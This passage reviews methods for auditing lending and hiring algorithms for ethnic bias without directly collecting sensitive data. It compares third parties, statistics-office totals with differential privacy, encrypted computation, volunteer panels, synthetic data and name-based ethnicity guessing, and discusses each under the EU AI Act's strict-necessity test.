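*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about giving data to check hiring software for bias. Participants rated each feature of a scheme, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

| Feature of the scheme | Average acceptance |
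|---|---|
| A research centre stores the data | 77 |
| A commercial company stores the data | 57 |
| Anonymised and encrypted data | 76 |
| The same, split so that no party has full access | 86 |
| No payment | 40 |
| A $5 gift card | 80 |

Participants ranked privacy protection first among the features and payment last, but payment influenced them most when they chose between complete schemes. Non-white participants were somewhat more willing than white participants to share data under basic protection (80 versus 74), which is evidence against the common assumption that minorities will be the most reluctant.

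The respondents already took surveys for money, and He and colleagues had first explained the purpose and the safeguards to them. None of them had to give real data to an employer, so the survey is better evidence of which schemes people prefer than of how many would take part. Paying people to take part also raises a legal problem, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given.

### A third party that holds the trait

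In *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, Veale and Binns (2017) proposed that a trusted third party store the sensitive data. For a loan, applicants would tell the third party their ethnicity, and the lender would send it each applicant's score and the lending decision. The third party would match the two sets of records and return only the approval rate for each group. If the lender also sent repayment records, the third party could calculate how often the model wrongly turned down reliable borrowers.

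The lender never sees anyone's ethnicity, but the third party sees it for everyone who takes part, and someone could hack its database. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, add that the lender may have to disclose its model, which it might regard as a trade secret. This is a concern if the third party has to run the model itself, but not if it only compares past decisions.

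Veale and Binns also wanted the third party to help build fairer models, but it would have to be careful about what it sent back. For example, Kamiran and Calders' reweighting method gives each combination of group and outcome its own weight, so a developer who received the weights could work out who belonged to which group. The third party could instead train the model itself, or test several candidate models and report the gap for each.

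Article 4a does little to help this arrangement, because it covers providers and deployers and bars other parties from accessing data collected under it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists compliance questions based on the AI Act's earlier version of the rule, including whether providers have verified that their hosting and testing environments allow no external access or transfer. The third party would therefore have to collect the data itself, most plausibly with explicit consent. Applicants can refuse its request more freely than one from the lender, because the third party has no say over their loan.

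### Group totals from a statistics office

Where a state already records birthplaces, a lender doesn't need to ask applicants for theirs. The lender sends the statistics office a file of applicants with their decisions, and the office links it to the population register and returns totals for each group. DUO's audit worked this way. The lender still needs a legal basis for sending the file, and the office needs a law that allows it to link the data.

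The results are accurate for what the register contains. A register of birthplaces covers migrants and their children, but it usually misses minorities whose families have lived in the country for generations. It also does not record religion or sexual orientation.

Totals can still reveal something about individuals, especially if someone requests them twice and only one person has joined the file in between. Differential privacy guards against this by adding random noise to each count. A smaller value of the parameter ε means more noise and more privacy. In a common version, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 3 people when ε is 0.5 and about 28 when it is 0.05.

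Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants, 200 of them from a minority, and approves 90 of the 200, or 45%. With ε at 0.5, noise in the numbers of approved and refused applicants typically shifts the minority's approval rate by about 1 percentage point. With the stronger protection of ε at 0.05, the shift is about 10 points, which could hide most of a 15-point gap in approval rates. With 50,000 applicants, including 10,000 from the minority, the same protection shifts the rate by only about 0.2 points.

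Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) found much the same pattern in *Access Denied*, where they simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health insurance coverage. Auditors needed an ε of about 0.5 for reliable results with 1,000 people, but could use 0.05 with more than 5,000. They also report that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only group totals when it examined the childcare benefits algorithm, and that its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

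Totals are less useful for correcting bias. The lender could ask the office to compare several models and choose the one with the smallest gap, but it could not reweight its training data without knowing each borrower's group. The lender also has to know which groups to ask about. Partly for this reason, Holstege and colleagues developed their clustering tool, which uses no demographic data to search for groups that a model treats differently. The tool cannot show whether such a group is mostly of one ethnic origin.

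### Computing on encrypted traits

Encrypted computation lets two organisations calculate a group total without either being able to read anyone's trait. In the method of Kilbertus and colleagues, the applicant's browser splits their answer about the trait into two numbers and sends one to the lender and the other to a regulator.

A small version uses only the numbers 0 to 99 and starts again at 0 after 99. An applicant who belongs to the minority has the value 1, and anyone else has 0. The browser picks a random number, sends it to the regulator, and sends the lender the value minus that number. Here are three approved applicants:

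| Applicant | True value | Regulator receives | Lender receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| B | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| C | 1 | 15 | 86 |
| Sum, starting again after 99 | 2 | 34 | 68 |

Each number looks random to whoever receives it. But when the lender and the regulator each add up their column and combine the sums, they get 34 + 68 = 102, which becomes 2. They learn that two of the three approved applicants belong to the minority, but not which two. Doing the same for refused applicants gives the approval rate for each group.

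Kilbertus and colleagues used a more elaborate version for three tasks. The regulator could certify, without seeing the lender's model, that it met a fairness condition. The lender could train a model to meet that condition. An applicant who suspected the lender of switching models after certification could have the regulator check whether the certified model would have given her the same result.

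On five real datasets, certification took less than a second, while training on a laptop took between 1 and 111 minutes. Accuracy stayed within 4 percentage points of a method without encryption. However, the researchers trained only logistic regression, and they had trouble with a dataset that contained seven sensitive traits, one of which had only ten positive cases. On that dataset, the model tended to refuse everyone as the researchers tightened the fairness condition. The privacy guarantee also fails if the lender and the regulator combine the numbers they hold.

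The scheme in He and colleagues' survey differs slightly because a trusted third party receives each answer and then splits it. This is simpler for applicants, but the third party sees the trait before it is protected. The survey also mentions the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which uses encrypted computation to measure pay gaps by gender and race. The method therefore works outside the laboratory, though on a somewhat different problem, since the employers already have data on their staff and want to keep their payrolls private.

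Encryption probably does not take the lender outside Article 9, because the purpose of the calculation is to use applicants' ethnicity. He and colleagues treat encryption as one of the safeguards that the AI Act requires. It fits the Act's ban on access by other parties better than handing the data to an ordinary third party does. In the design by Kilbertus and colleagues, the applicant sends a number directly to the regulator, which cannot read the trait from it.

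### Volunteers and test panels

An equality body or university could also recruit volunteers, ask about their ethnicity with their explicit consent, and run their other details through the lender's model. The lender would see only ordinary applications, without the ethnicity data. Volunteers who don't need a loan can refuse without losing anything, so their consent is more likely to be valid than an applicant's.

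A panel can show how the model scores different people but not whom it wrongly refuses, because the volunteers never borrow and so nobody can observe whether they would repay. Volunteers may also differ from real applicants, and even if they don't, a small panel can mislead. In Zaccour and colleagues' simulations, when the true gap was 7 percentage points, more than a tenth of the 1,000-person samples and a quarter of the 500-person samples showed the wrong group as disadvantaged.

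US law gives consumer lenders an incentive to ask applicants about their race and sex, according to Bogen and colleagues. Lenders may collect this data for a self-test. If the test suggests a violation, the lender must look for the cause, but government agencies usually cannot obtain the results for an investigation. Article 4a offers no such protection, so a European lender takes a greater risk by testing itself.

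### Synthetic data

A generator learns the statistical patterns in a real dataset and produces records of invented people, which an auditor can study without seeing anyone's actual details. These records are useful for an audit only if they preserve the pattern the auditor is looking for.

Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators, and all of them hid disparities. PrivBayes always made the groups appear to fare equally, whatever the real difference, and the other three showed only part of it. Where the real gap was large, less than 1% of the tabulated estimates fell within the range that the real data supported.

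The large gaps were artificial, because the researchers had moved 95% of the people with a positive prediction into the disadvantaged group. Both datasets were also American. A better generator might reproduce gaps more accurately, but until someone shows that it does, a finding of "no bias" in synthetic data is very weak evidence. Using such data to correct a model is no safer, because the developer would be correcting a gap of the wrong size.

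### Guessing the trait from names and addresses

The lender could instead estimate ethnicity from data it already has. The usual American method combines how common the applicant's surname is in each ethnic group with the ethnic make-up of their neighbourhood. It costs little and requires no new questions, but it leaves the lender with a guess about every applicant's ethnicity.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan, of whom 2,000 belong to a minority. The lender approves 45% of the minority and 60% of the majority, so the true gap is 15 percentage points. Its program labels 1,200 of the minority applicants correctly and the other 800 as majority. It also labels 800 majority applicants as minority. If these errors are unrelated to who gets a loan, the 2,000 people labelled as minority include 540 approved minority applicants and 480 approved majority applicants, an approval rate of 51%.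 The rate among those labelled as majority is 58.5%, so the measured gap is only 7.5 points.

When errors are unrelated to approval, the shrinkage follows a simple formula:

measured gap = true gap × (share of minority labels that are right + share of majority labels that are right − 1)

Here it is 15 × (0.6 + 0.9 − 1) = 7.5. A lender that knew the two shares from a small sample could correct the error by dividing 7.5 by 0.5, which gives the original 15.

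But the errors often are related to approval. A program that relies on addresses mostly recognises minority applicants in segregated, poorer districts, whom the lender may refuse more often. Suppose it approves 35% of the minority applicants the program recognises and 60% of those it misses. Among majority applicants, it approves 45% of those the program mislabels and 61.7% of the rest. The overall approval rates are the same as before, but the measured gap is now three times as large:

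| | True groups | Guessed, errors unrelated to approval | Guessed, errors concentrated in poorer districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority approval rate | 45% | 51% | 39% |
| Majority approval rate | 60% | 58.5% | 61.5% |
| Gap in percentage points | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 |

The program is right equally often in both cases. If the lender applied the earlier correction to the last column, it would get a gap of 45 points, so it also has to check how approval differs between people whose group the program guesses correctly and people whose group it guesses wrongly. Papageorgiou reports that common inference methods tend to overestimate disparities, as in the last column. Using the guesses to correct the model is even riskier, because the lender would be equalising guessed groups instead of real ones.

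### Whether a guess is sensitive data, and whether it is necessary

Papageorgiou considers the names and addresses fed into such a program separately from its guesses about ethnicity. These inputs count as special category data under the CJEU's broad test when they can reveal ethnicity. She argues that they would usually qualify even under narrower tests, because a lender that runs such a program wants to learn the trait and can easily do so. Their status is in real doubt only under a test of reliability, since the programs are less accurate for some groups than for others.

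Papageorgiou relies on *Nowak*, a 2017 judgment in which the CJEU held that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. A program's guess that an applicant belongs to a minority is similar to such an opinion. The guess directly describes the applicant's ethnic origin, so it is special category data even if it is wrong. Papageorgiou sees more room for argument if a program estimates only the ethnic make-up of a whole dataset. That would help the lender less than it seems, because the program would still have to process each applicant's name.

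If guessing is processing of special category data, the lender has to show that it is necessary. Papageorgiou compares it with asking people directly, on three criteria:

- **Intrusiveness:** Guessing uses more data and takes away people's control over how others describe them. But a list of stated ethnicities is easier to misuse than a list of names from which someone would first have to infer them. She leans towards giving the risk of discrimination more weight than the loss of control.
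- **Effectiveness:** Accurate answers from the people themselves normally give better results. An exception is discrimination based on how others see someone. If staff reject foreign-sounding names, a guess from the name may identify the affected group better than the applicant's own answer.
- **Reasonableness:** The law does not demand alternatives that are impossible or prohibitively expensive, which favours guessing. She would also rule out morally objectionable inferences, such as predicting sexual orientation from a face.

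She reaches no general conclusion because the result depends on the model, the trait and the purpose. She analyses Article 10(5) of the AI Act, but Article 4a retains the same requirement of strict necessity.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Who can read a person's trait | Accuracy | Main cost | Can it support correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third party | The third party | High if enough people take part | A body that both sides trust | Yes, if it trains or compares models |
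| Statistics office | The office | High for large groups in its register | Low where a register exists | Only by comparing models |
| Encrypted computation | Only the person, if nobody colludes | High if enough people take part | A second party and specialised software | Yes, shown for simple models |
| Test panel | The organiser | Depends on who volunteers | Recruiting and paying people | Yes, with a large panel and consent |
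| Synthetic data | Whoever has the original data | Poor in tests | Low | Not reliably |
| Guessing | The lender, with errors | Can understate or overstate the gap | Very low | Yes, but for guessed groups |

A statistics office, where one can help, is the best choice for detecting a gap between large groups. Encrypted computation best combines protecting privacy with correcting bias, but few lenders could set it up alone. Standard software is little help without demographic data. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) lists six well-known fairness toolkits, including ones from Microsoft, IBM and Google, and all six require such data.

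### What the alternatives mean for strict necessity

Article 4a requires the lender to consider other data first, and of the six methods, synthetic data and anonymous totals from a statistics office are the clearest examples of such data. Guessing applicants' ethnicity and computing on it in encrypted form both involve processing it, so the availability of these methods does not by itself stop the lender from relying on Article 4a. Their availability is relevant to whether the lender has chosen the least intrusive way to use the data.

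The word "strictly" could make this test very hard to meet. Papageorgiou thinks it might mean that testing must be impossible without sensitive data, or it might leave some room to reject impractical alternatives. The condition on other data, as printed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, supports the second reading because it concerns whether such data could serve the purpose "effectively". A lender could cite Zaccour and colleagues to explain why it did not use synthetic data, but it could not dismiss a statistics office's totals so easily.

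If the totals show no gap worth correcting, the lender has no reason to collect anyone's ethnicity. It has a much stronger case for collecting a limited sample to retrain the model if the gap is large and choosing between models does not close it.

The lender's judgment could still turn out to be wrong. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers prove, after a recruitment system is in use, that its developer could have corrected the bias with census data and had collected sensitive data unnecessarily. Whether collection is necessary can also change. If a statistics office starts offering to link lenders' files next year, a lender that could justify collecting ethnicity data this year may not be able to justify collecting it again for its next sample.
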